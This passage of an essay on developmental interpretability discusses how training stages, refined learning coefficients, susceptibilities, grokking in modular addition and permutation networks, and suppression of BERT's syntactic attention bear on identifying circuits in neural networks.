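During the collapse, the model continued to improve on typical sequences but became worse at inferring the rule when the inputs were unusually large. LR3 and LR4 are two clear stages that cover more than half of training, yet the main structural change anyone has found in them is that weights stop mattering. This is evidence against the sufficiency claim, that forming in a stage is enough to show that something is a unit. The counterexample is not conclusive, because Hoogland and colleagues only conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC.

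Loss can also help to create parts, as when fingers in an embryo separate because the cells between them die. Something similar may happen here, because several heads became easy to tell apart when they settled into fixed patterns of attention, such as always attending to the previous output. However, these patterns began to appear near the end of LR2, so LR3 and LR4 do not mark their origin.

Which stage boundaries are found also depends on the measure used. Researchers describe the loss around a set of weights by its curvature more often than by the LLC, but in the regression model, standard curvature measures revealed only one of the four boundaries found with the LLC.

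### One curve for each head

To find out where in the network a change happens, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated a separate LLC for each of the 16 heads in the same language model. For each head, they held all the other weights fixed and measured the volume of good settings for that head's weights alone. They called this a refined LLC. They also refined the LLC by computing the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code. A head's LLC on code measures how tightly code constrains its weights.

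The curves for different heads were similar at first and then diverged. To check whether the differences were meaningful, Wang and colleagues independently classified the heads by what they did at the end of training. They ablated each head and looked for a pattern in the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and 11 multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from" or an opening and closing bracket.

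They then used K-means to group similar curves, without any information about what the heads do. The groups matched the functional types. Among the multigram heads, those that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher LLCs. The induction heads, which follow a simple general rule, had low LLCs.

Such a match is not hard to obtain with only eight curves in each layer. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, because the usual measures of cluster quality did not work on so few curves. With only two groups in the first layer, one multigram head was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. The multigram category is also partly a catch-all for the heads left over after they had identified the other types. It is more persuasive that the groups from this run also sorted most of the heads correctly in three runs from other seeds.

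Wang and colleagues also followed the effect of ablating each head through training, and those curves distinguished several of the types that the LLC separates. One version of ablation ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the LLC did. This makes the result more credible, but it also means that singular learning theory isn't needed to see that different heads have different histories.

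### Kinds of head and the circuits they form

Wang and colleagues grouped the heads of each layer separately, so their method cannot return the induction circuit, which spans both layers, as a single group.

Even with the layers pooled, heads with similar curves would probably still have been heads that do similar work. A biologist who sorts cells by how they develop will separate muscle cells from nerve cells. This is a good classification, but it does not identify the heart, which contains both. Wagner and others make the same distinction in their account of character identity mechanisms, which gives cell types and organs different kinds of mechanism. A head's refined LLC curve is evidence of its type, but showing that several heads form one unit requires evidence that they work together.

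The two induction heads are of the same type but developed differently. Their LLCs on ordinary text were almost identical at the end of training, but on code, head 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC than head 1:7. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had partly specialised in repetitions that are common in code. Ablation supported this, as the predictions that suffered most without 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters. The curves for code also suggested that 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6, and the heads' contributions to in-context learning appeared in the same order.

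By the test of variational independence, this is a reason to count the two heads separately. However, Chen and colleagues studied different models and found that the training examples that influence one induction head also influence the others. The two findings can both be right if the specialisation is slight. The number of induction heads in this circuit also varies between training seeds. Of the four seeds that Wang and colleagues compared, two produced a pair of induction heads and two produced only one.

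Some seeds also had no LM3 because the LLC of the whole model never fell, although every run developed at least one previous-token head and one induction head. In Hoogland and colleagues' earlier work, all five seeds went through LM1 to LM4. If the later finding that some runs skip LM3 is right, a network can build the induction circuit without going through one of the two stages that supposedly mark its formation.

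### The multigram circuit

Some multigrams are too complicated for one head. For example, a model that closes nested brackets has to track which ones are still open. Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in the two layers work together on these multigrams, and that this displaces some of the simple multigrams the heads had memorised earlier.

They tested the idea by computing each head's LLC on the predictions of a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler multigrams. The curves resembled the ordinary ones until about LM3, then dropped below them. The first-layer multigram heads had some of the largest relative drops. This was surprising because ablation showed that these heads were mainly involved in multigrams throughout training. The researchers proposed that the heads had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer.

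One second-layer head closes brackets, and the researchers tested where it gets its information. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated, stored the bracket head's output, and pasted only that output into a normal run. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at about the point in training that the LLC curves had suggested. On sentences without nesting, it made little difference by the end of training. Composition between the multigram heads of the two layers also rose during LM4, for all of them together.

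This is the strongest support for the clue claim in this case. A change in the training history led researchers to discover cooperation between heads, and a causal test then confirmed part of it. This work also goes somewhat beyond the retrospective matching that Barez and colleagues criticise, although the researchers still used checkpoints from a completed run.

But the discovery makes the stages less useful for counting circuits. On this account, parts of two circuits form during LM4, and the induction circuit forms over at least two stages. It is also unclear which heads belong to the new circuit. If it includes every multigram head, it contains 11 of the model's 16 heads. That is close to the problem raised in the 2023 proposal, that a single change might involve most of the network. The causal evidence covers only the bracket head, and the case for including the others rests mainly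 on composition.

### How far to trust the curves

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. A random walk from such a point may drift downhill, in which case the estimate can be negative. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable values by pulling the walk back strongly towards its start, but no theory yet explains what those values measure. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the exact values are accurate, but they expect a head with a higher estimate than another to have a higher true LLC too.

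The stage boundaries also depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed, how flat a plateau must be, and whether the LLC is plotted against the step number or its logarithm. Hoogland and colleagues used the logarithm. The slope on that scale is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so peaks and troughs occur at the same steps on both scales. However, a stretch in which the LLC only changes more slowly can count as a plateau on one scale but not on the other. Once these choices are made, a program can find the boundaries without human judgement, but different choices may give different stages.

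In LM3, the LLC normally falls from about step 6,500 to step 8,500. When Wang and colleagues recomputed it on other kinds of text, with slightly different settings, the fall sometimes ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000. The start had moved by 1,000 steps, half the length of the stage, and they attributed the change to the settings rather than the text.

The largest gap, which the 2023 proposal acknowledged, is between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Earlier researchers found that both processes make rapid transitions that show up in the LLC in small networks called autoencoders. Nobody has shown this for the language model's stages, so there is no proof that they are phase transitions in the mathematical sense.

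Some stages also fit the theory poorly. In the standard account, each transition lowers the loss and raises the LLC, but the LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. The formula does favour a lower LLC when the loss is equal, but ideal Bayesian inference would not have concentrated on the more complicated solution in the first place. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account of these stages as an open problem and do not settle whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure.

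### Finding structure in a finished model

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they needed the training history to group the heads confidently, because LLCs at the end of training were not enough on their own. A newer method from the same research group has largely removed this need.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, a name they took from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material to a magnetic field. They asked how a head would respond if one kind of text became slightly more common in the training data. Retraining the model for every such change would be far too expensive, but the answer can be estimated by disturbing the weights of a single checkpoint. For a head *C* and a token *y* that follows a text *x*, the susceptibility is

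χ = −Cov(change in overall loss when only *C* varies, loss on *y* after *x* − overall loss),

where Cov is the covariance over many small random disturbances of the weights. Suppose that the disturbances of a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make *y* less likely. The susceptibility is then negative, after an adjustment for the head's average, and Baker and colleagues conclude that the head supports this prediction. If it is positive, they conclude that the head works against it.

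Doing this for every head and a large sample of tokens produces a table of numbers. Baker and colleagues analyzed the table with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. In the two-layer language model, this separated the induction heads from the multigram heads without using earlier checkpoints. The signal is small. In the second layer, the largest component accounted for over 99% of the variation, leaving less than 1% for the components that distinguish heads by what they do.

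A head's susceptibilities correlated very little with the effect of ablating it. Baker and colleagues took this as a sign that the method adds new information. It could also mean that susceptibilities are a poor measure of how much the finished model relies on a head. The bracket study of Pythia-1B raised the same doubt about a related measure.

The method finds far more in a larger model, Pythia-14M, which has about 14 million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context at the model's final checkpoint and found 510 groups of tokens to which the heads respond in similar ways. The groups depend on how a token is used as well as on which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different group from one that marks emphasis, while the letters *h*, *u* and *y* share a group when they are variables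 after a multiplication sign.

These groups are probably not artifacts of the method. When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, tokens from the same group still lay close together, unlike random sets of tokens. About half of the groups also matched features from sparse autoencoders, a separate technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match, because several features can be active on one token, while their method puts each token in a single group.

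Researchers can therefore find this kind of structure from the final weights and a sample of text, without the training history. Checkpoints are still valuable because they show when a response develops and how the structure came about. For example, in *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues tracked susceptibilities through training and saw the pattern associated with induction grow as the circuit formed.

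A group of tokens is not yet a unit of computation. Pythia-14M has many more groups than heads, so most groups cannot have a head to themselves. Gordon and colleagues regard each group as the signature of some internal structure that formed in response to a pattern in the data. They have not shown which weights make up that structure, or that removing those weights would affect only that group.

### Changing the data to change the structure

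If susceptibilities predict how a model responds to a change in its data, researchers can work backwards from a desired response to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. The predicted change in the model's structure is *d*μ = χ *dh*, where χ represents the susceptibilities and *dh* is a small change in the data. They solve for *dh* and retrain the model on the altered data.

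One of Wang and Murfet's experiments concerns the missing link between Bayesian theory and gradient descent. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correct, but left out of the training data strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could then fit this data perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest or by checking that the two counts are equal. Since both rules have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's.

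They trained 100 new models on each version of the data and tested them on the held-out strings, which a model gets right if it checks nesting but wrong if it only counts. Average accuracy was 31% with the original data. After they added strings that nest correctly except for two extra closing brackets, the LLC rose for the nesting rule and stayed nearly the same for counting. Accuracy fell to 0.4%, so essentially every model had learned to count, as the theory predicted.

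Wang and Murfet designed a second set of strings to discourage counting, and it raised accuracy to 50%. The LLC of the counting rule was supposed to rise, but both LLCs fell, and that of the nesting rule fell more. The result still agrees with the principle that the rule with the lower LLC is favored, but it shows that the method for choosing the data does not always have the intended effect. They still describe the link to gradient descent as a hypothesis.

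The other main experiment returns to the induction circuit. Using susceptibilities from the finished two-layer model, the researchers identified the tokens most closely associated with induction, which are mostly repetitions of something earlier in the text. They then trained new models in which these tokens had zero, one, two or four times their usual weight in training, with four models for each setting. Induction heads hardly formed at zero weight, and they formed sooner and became stronger when the weight was higher than usual. Models with the usual weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with the highest weight often had three.

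The previous-token heads are in a different layer from the induction heads and begin to strengthen in a different stage, but the two weakened together when training ignored the tokens that complete repetitions. I think this is better evidence than the LLC curves that the circuit is one unit, although ignoring these tokens also removes whatever else the model would have learned from them. Wang and Murfet changed the weighting throughout training, so the experiment does not show whether LM3 or LM4 is the stage that matters. Testing that would require ignoring the same tokens during only one stage and then restoring them.

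## Grokking in modular addition

Grokking is much easier to see than the stages in the two-layer language model, most of which researchers needed the LLC to find. A network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, its accuracy on new ones rises steeply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers. Some researchers then suspected that only transformers grok, but others soon observed it in simpler networks, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts.

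In the best-studied case, the circuit responsible for the new ability began to grow thousands of steps before the jump, even though the jump looks like the origin of a unit because the network gains a whole ability in a short time.

### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The transformer had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and kept the other pairs for testing.

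From the weights of the finished network, they concluded that it had turned addition into rotation. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes round the circle before it repeats. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

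cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the correct answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 lies three sevenths of the way round the circle and 5 lies five sevenths of the way round. Together they make eight sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same place as one seventh. The scores are:

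| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, but adding frequency 2 increases the margin to 1.60. A second frequency matters even more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the correct answer, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

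Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Most of the neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple function of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

### The circuit grows before the jump

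Nanda and colleagues then used the trained network's algorithm to study earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly and reveal progress towards an ability before it appears in behaviour. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the output that represent *a* + *b* at the five frequencies, which shows how well the general circuit would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed these frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network could do by memorisation.

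| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary loss on the training pairs stayed flat while the excluded loss rose. The network performed equally well on these pairs but relied increasingly on the five frequencies. It still failed on new pairs because what it had memorised interfered with the circuit's output. When the researchers removed everything outside the five frequencies from the output, performance improved earlier in training than it did in the unmodified network.

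The sudden jump thus marks the removal of memorisation, several thousand epochs after the circuit began to form. Circuit formation and cleanup are not fully separate, however. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bent at about the time of the jump, so the circuit was still getting stronger.

Nanda and colleagues attributed the cleanup to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weights stay large only if they reduce the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Memorising takes more weight as the number of pairs grows, while a general rule can handle any number of pairs with the same weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never grokked and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit did not form at all.

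Barez and colleagues report that later researchers developed this into a theory that a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. The theory correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops at partial accuracy.

The delay between memorising and generalising depends on the amount of training data as much as on the circuit. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised without first overfitting, but still learned to add using a few frequencies. The amount of data also mattered for induction heads. In a task with repeated sequences, a small transformer that saw new data at every step learned abruptly but did not grok, because its training and test losses fell together.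 It did grok when it had only 512 training examples.

### Representations or cosets

Networks that learn to combine permutations go through the same kind of transition, but researchers disagreed about what the parts of these networks are. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement. These rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition, and they can be pictured as rotations of a circle.

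Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to combine permutations of five objects. They explained its behaviour in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each permutation, so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On their account the network looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by

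trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹),

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c* and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest for the correct answer. For rotations of a circle, it equals 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the addition circuit is a special case and each frequency is a separate representation.

Their main network used two representations. It used seven neurons for the "sign" representation, which records only whether a permutation consists of an even or an odd number of swaps. It used another 119 for the "standard" representation, which consists of four-by-four matrices. The remaining two neurons were always off.

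Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized classes of permutations with something in common, such as having object 5 in first place. Each neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second. The sum is zero if and only if the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset, so a nonzero sum counts against the answers in that coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object in each position, are enough to identify any permutation.

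Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. Over 99.2% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and the concentration was usually almost perfect. Apart from the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices.

The researchers also tested the idea causally. If only cancellation matters, reversing the signs of both numbers should not reduce accuracy, and it stayed at 100%. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed only one sign. The neurons normally output zero when their total is negative, which discards some evidence of a failure to cancel. When the researchers made the neurons output the absolute value of the total instead, the loss fell to a tiny fraction of its previous value.

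Training history doesn't show which of these accounts is correct. Chughtai and colleagues tracked the representations as they strengthened and found the same three phases as in modular addition. Stander and colleagues tracked the cosets, and found that one neuron responded to its coset only roughly at step 100,000 but almost exactly at step 130,000. Whether researchers divide the network into representations or cosets, they could claim that their units formed during training.

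*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two descriptions are compatible but incomplete. The matrices of the standard representation permute five evenly spaced vectors, and the paper found that the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Each of these neurons follows the representation and also concentrates on cosets. The coset tests are therefore components of a larger circuit, and explaining why the correct answer gets the highest score requires considering all the pairs together.

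This also explained why networks learn the standard representation more often than another representation of the same group, even though their matrices are the same size. The other representation's smallest suitable set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by trying to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network in less time than checking every input would take. Their own explanation gave a bound near 100% for about half of 100 networks and a bound of zero for most of the others. The coset explanation never gave a useful bound. A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the proof may make overly cautious assumptions. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the effects were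 in the same direction as in the original experiments. The original results are therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they first appeared.

### Two algorithms that turned out to be nearly one

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the trigonometric algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. A Clock network adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which requires only addition. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives the direction of 8, which is the same as 1. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about the sum, so the network needs other frequencies.

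Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm a network learned, Clock or Pizza, changed sharply as they varied the network's width and attention strength. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. If this is right, a researcher cannot infer which algorithm a network has learned just from seeing it grok.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) largely removed the contrast in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, called an approximate coset, and the correct answer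 is the one that appears in every set. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

At this level of description, Clock and Pizza could still be two ways of carrying out one plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared them in more detail in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's activity forms across all possible inputs. This shape should be a circle for a Clock and a filled disc for a Pizza. Both kinds of network produced the disc, including one supposed Clock and one supposed Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each kind and found almost the same distribution of neuron responses in both sets. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally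 in practice".

Those 703 networks learned addition modulo 59 from 90% of the pairs, so they probably did not go through the long delay that Nanda and colleagues studied. Still, the result casts doubt on the claim that the original network had a step that multiplied sines and cosines. It casts much less doubt on the dates of the three phases, because Nanda and colleagues computed the restricted and excluded losses from frequencies in the output, and both kinds of network use such frequencies however they produce them.

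The dispute about permutations is less settled. McCracken and colleagues note that approximate cosets fit well with Stander and colleagues' findings, but they present the idea that their account extends to other groups as a conjecture to test. Wu and colleagues' account of permutations is still the more detailed one, but it explains only about half of the networks they trained.

### Dating a circuit without knowing the algorithm

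Researchers can compute the restricted loss only if they already know which frequencies the finished network uses. Barez and colleagues note that most progress measures similarly require knowledge of the finished mechanism. Researchers can therefore use such a measure to see when a known circuit developed, but not to discover an unknown one.

Nanda and colleagues partly avoided the problem by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value. This gave broadly similar curves without requiring them to select the important frequencies, but they still had to know that the network used frequencies. Measuring the total size of the weights doesn't require this knowledge. That total fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, so its most visible change again marks the removal of memorisation.

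Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, proposed a more general measure based on how neurons share information. For *n* variables, it is

Ω = (*n* − 2)*H*(all) + the sum over *j* of [*H*(*j*) − *H*(all except *j*)],

where *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the variables in brackets. Suppose that three neurons each take the value 0 or 1. If they are copies of one random bit, Ω is 1, and a positive value means that the information is mostly redundant. If two of them are independent random bits and the third shows whether the two differ, Ω is −1. A negative value indicates synergy, because no pair of these neurons reveals any relationship, but all three together do.

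Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons to add modulo 97, sorted the neurons into ten groups, and searched for combinations of groups with the most synergy. Synergy rose rapidly before accuracy on new pairs did, then fell as accuracy improved. With weak weight decay, it rose, fell and rose again before the network generalised. An early peak in synergy also seemed to distinguish networks that later grokked from those that did not, though the researchers wanted more models and statistical tests before relying on this.

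A defender of the developmental criterion can reply that accuracy on new examples was the wrong measure. With a measure like synergy, which requires no knowledge of the algorithm, researchers would find the real stage and date the circuit correctly. This is a good reply to the objection that the jump comes too late, and it supports the clue claim. Researchers often choose a poor measure first, and another measure may track a circuit's growth even when accuracy lags behind it.

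Clauw and colleagues compared synergy with loss and accuracy, not with the growth of individual frequencies, so they have not shown that synergy indicates when the trigonometric circuit forms. Knowing when it forms would also not settle which parts of the network belong to it. They trained the most synergistic neurons alone and found that these could learn to generalise, in one case sooner than the full network. However, in the networks where synergy rose only once, the remaining neurons did not do much worse.

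### What the transition picks out

The jump in accuracy during grokking is a poor guide to which weights are relevant. Weight decay acts on the whole network, and the memorising weights shrink while accuracy jumps, so selecting the weights that changed most during the jump could easily pick out the memorising ones. The restricted loss gives a better date for when the generalising mechanism formed, but it measures the network's output rather than its weights. Researchers assigned neurons to frequencies by analysing the finished network, where the division is fairly clean, although 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit a single frequency well.

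The transition also doesn't determine how many units there are. In the main addition network, five frequencies grew during one phase, each with its own neurons and its own effect on the loss. They could be five units, or one, since the network needs several frequencies to separate the correct answer from incorrect ones. The criterion works better on networks trained on permutations. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the sign representation appeared near epoch 250 and the standard one near epoch 50,000, and another run had two episodes of grokking as it learned different representations. These differences in timing divide each network into units, and in the main network the division matches the grouping of the neurons. However, timing doesn't divide the standard representation into its 25 coset tests, and two representations that happened to form together would count as one unit.

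How well the circuit persists depends on how specifically it is described. The addition network was stable for the rest of training once cleanup ended. The memorised solution had also formed in a recognisable phase, but it had largely disappeared by then. Networks trained from different seeds learned the same type of algorithm but not the same frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' other four networks used only three or four frequencies each, and one of them relied on 40, 44 and 53, none of which the main network used. All five finished memorising at around epoch 1,400 but formed their circuits at different times. Chughtai and colleagues similarly found that both the number and the choice of representations varied across 50 seeds in permutation networks.

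Grokking supports the developmental criterion best in experiments that try to prevent the circuit from forming. Without weight decay, the network keeps its memorised answers but lacks the general circuit, so the effect is fairly selective. With plenty of data, the delay disappears but the circuit still forms. Nanda and colleagues changed the weight decay for entire runs, so their experiments don't isolate one phase. Switching it off at epoch 9,400, the boundary between circuit formation and cleanup, would isolate cleanup. If the circuit and the memorised answers both remained, that would confirm that the two phases affect different parts of the network. If the circuit also stopped growing, the boundary would look more like a feature of the plotted curves.

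## Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Changing the weight decay affects every weight in a network, so it is an imprecise way to test whether one structure matters. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tried a more targeted test. They picked a structure that forms abruptly, penalized it during training, and varied how long the penalty lasted. The experiment applies co-author Saphra's argument for studying how a network's structures develop.

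### Attention along grammatical relations

The network was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. BERT is a masked language model, so it predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token. The training procedure hides 15% of the tokens in a passage.

In a dependency grammar, every word in a sentence except one has a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "the cuckoo lays small eggs", the parent of *small* is *eggs*, and the parent of *eggs* is *lays*. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal et al., 2019) found that some of BERT's attention heads follow particular relations of this kind. The paper treated the word a head attends to most as the head's prediction. One head correctly linked direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, and another linked words like *the* to their nouns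 94.3% of the time. The best fixed rules, such as always choosing the next word, scored 40.0% and 51.7%.

No single head was good at identifying grammatical relations in general. The best one found 34.5% of all relations, compared with 26.3% for a fixed rule. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialized in particular relations but none that did well across all of them. They warned that attention weights may reveal little of what such models have learned about grammar.

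Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they find the best head for each relation and combine the results:

attachment score = word pairs that the best head for their relation finds / all related word pairs.

Suppose a text has 60 pairs of one kind and 40 of another. If the best head for the first kind finds 54 pairs and a different head finds 32 of the second kind, the score is 86%. This score describes a collection of heads selected by what they attend to.

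### The structure forms before the grammar

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three seeds, using about 13 billion tokens in the first 100,000 steps. The loss fell steeply from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off while the loss continued to fall.

Grammatical ability improved next. The researchers measured it with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "the patients respect themselves" and "the patients respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would give a score of 0.50.

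To date each change, they looked for the step *t* at which a curve *f* bends upwards most sharply, which is where

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

is largest, for a fixed interval Δ. The jumps remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores, such as the amount of attention on the correct word. They also remained when the researchers measured the progress of training by how far the weights had moved. This makes it unlikely that the scoring method or a burst of unusually large steps produced them.

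The order of events suggests that the structure helps a model learn grammar, but comparisons of finished models do not support this. Across 25 published BERT models trained from different seeds, those with higher attachment scores were no better at BLiMP or at predicting hidden words. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they trained small classifiers to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal activity of 32 language models. The classifiers' accuracy did not predict a model's overall BLiMP score. A model may still need some minimum of structure, and all of these models may have had it.

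Chen and colleagues seriously considered the possibility that the structure is a by-product, citing the human chin as a possible example from biology. Experiments on a finished model can't easily rule this out. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in Pythia-1B maintained or improved the model's accuracy on sentences such as "what did the cuckoo lay?", where the question word stands for a missing object. The finished model evidently uses those heads, but it might have learned the same grammar without them.

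### Penalising the structure

Chen and colleagues therefore added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that makes some solutions more costly:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × the sum, over related word pairs, of (strongest attention from parent to child + strongest attention from child to parent).

"Strongest" means the highest weight that any of the 144 heads gives. Training suppresses the structure when λ = 0.001 and promotes it when λ is negative. At λ = 0.001, a pair whose two weights are 0.9 and 0.3 adds 0.0012 to the loss. A passage with 400 such pairs adds 0.48, which is substantial next to a prediction loss of about 2.

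Some models had the penalty or the reward throughout training. Others had the penalty only at the beginning, and the researchers varied the step at which they removed it. The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Training | Steps | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
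|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

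The suppressed models were worse at everything after 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps they had nearly caught up on GLUE but not on BLiMP. The researchers concluded that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar.

Suppression appears to have impaired grammar in particular, rather than simply slowing learning down. In the table, the suppressed models after 300,000 steps had about the same prediction loss and GLUE scores as ordinary models after 100,000 steps, but their scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, were 0.12 lower. The size of this gap is uncertain, because there were only three seeds and the standard error of the suppressed models' score was 0.05.

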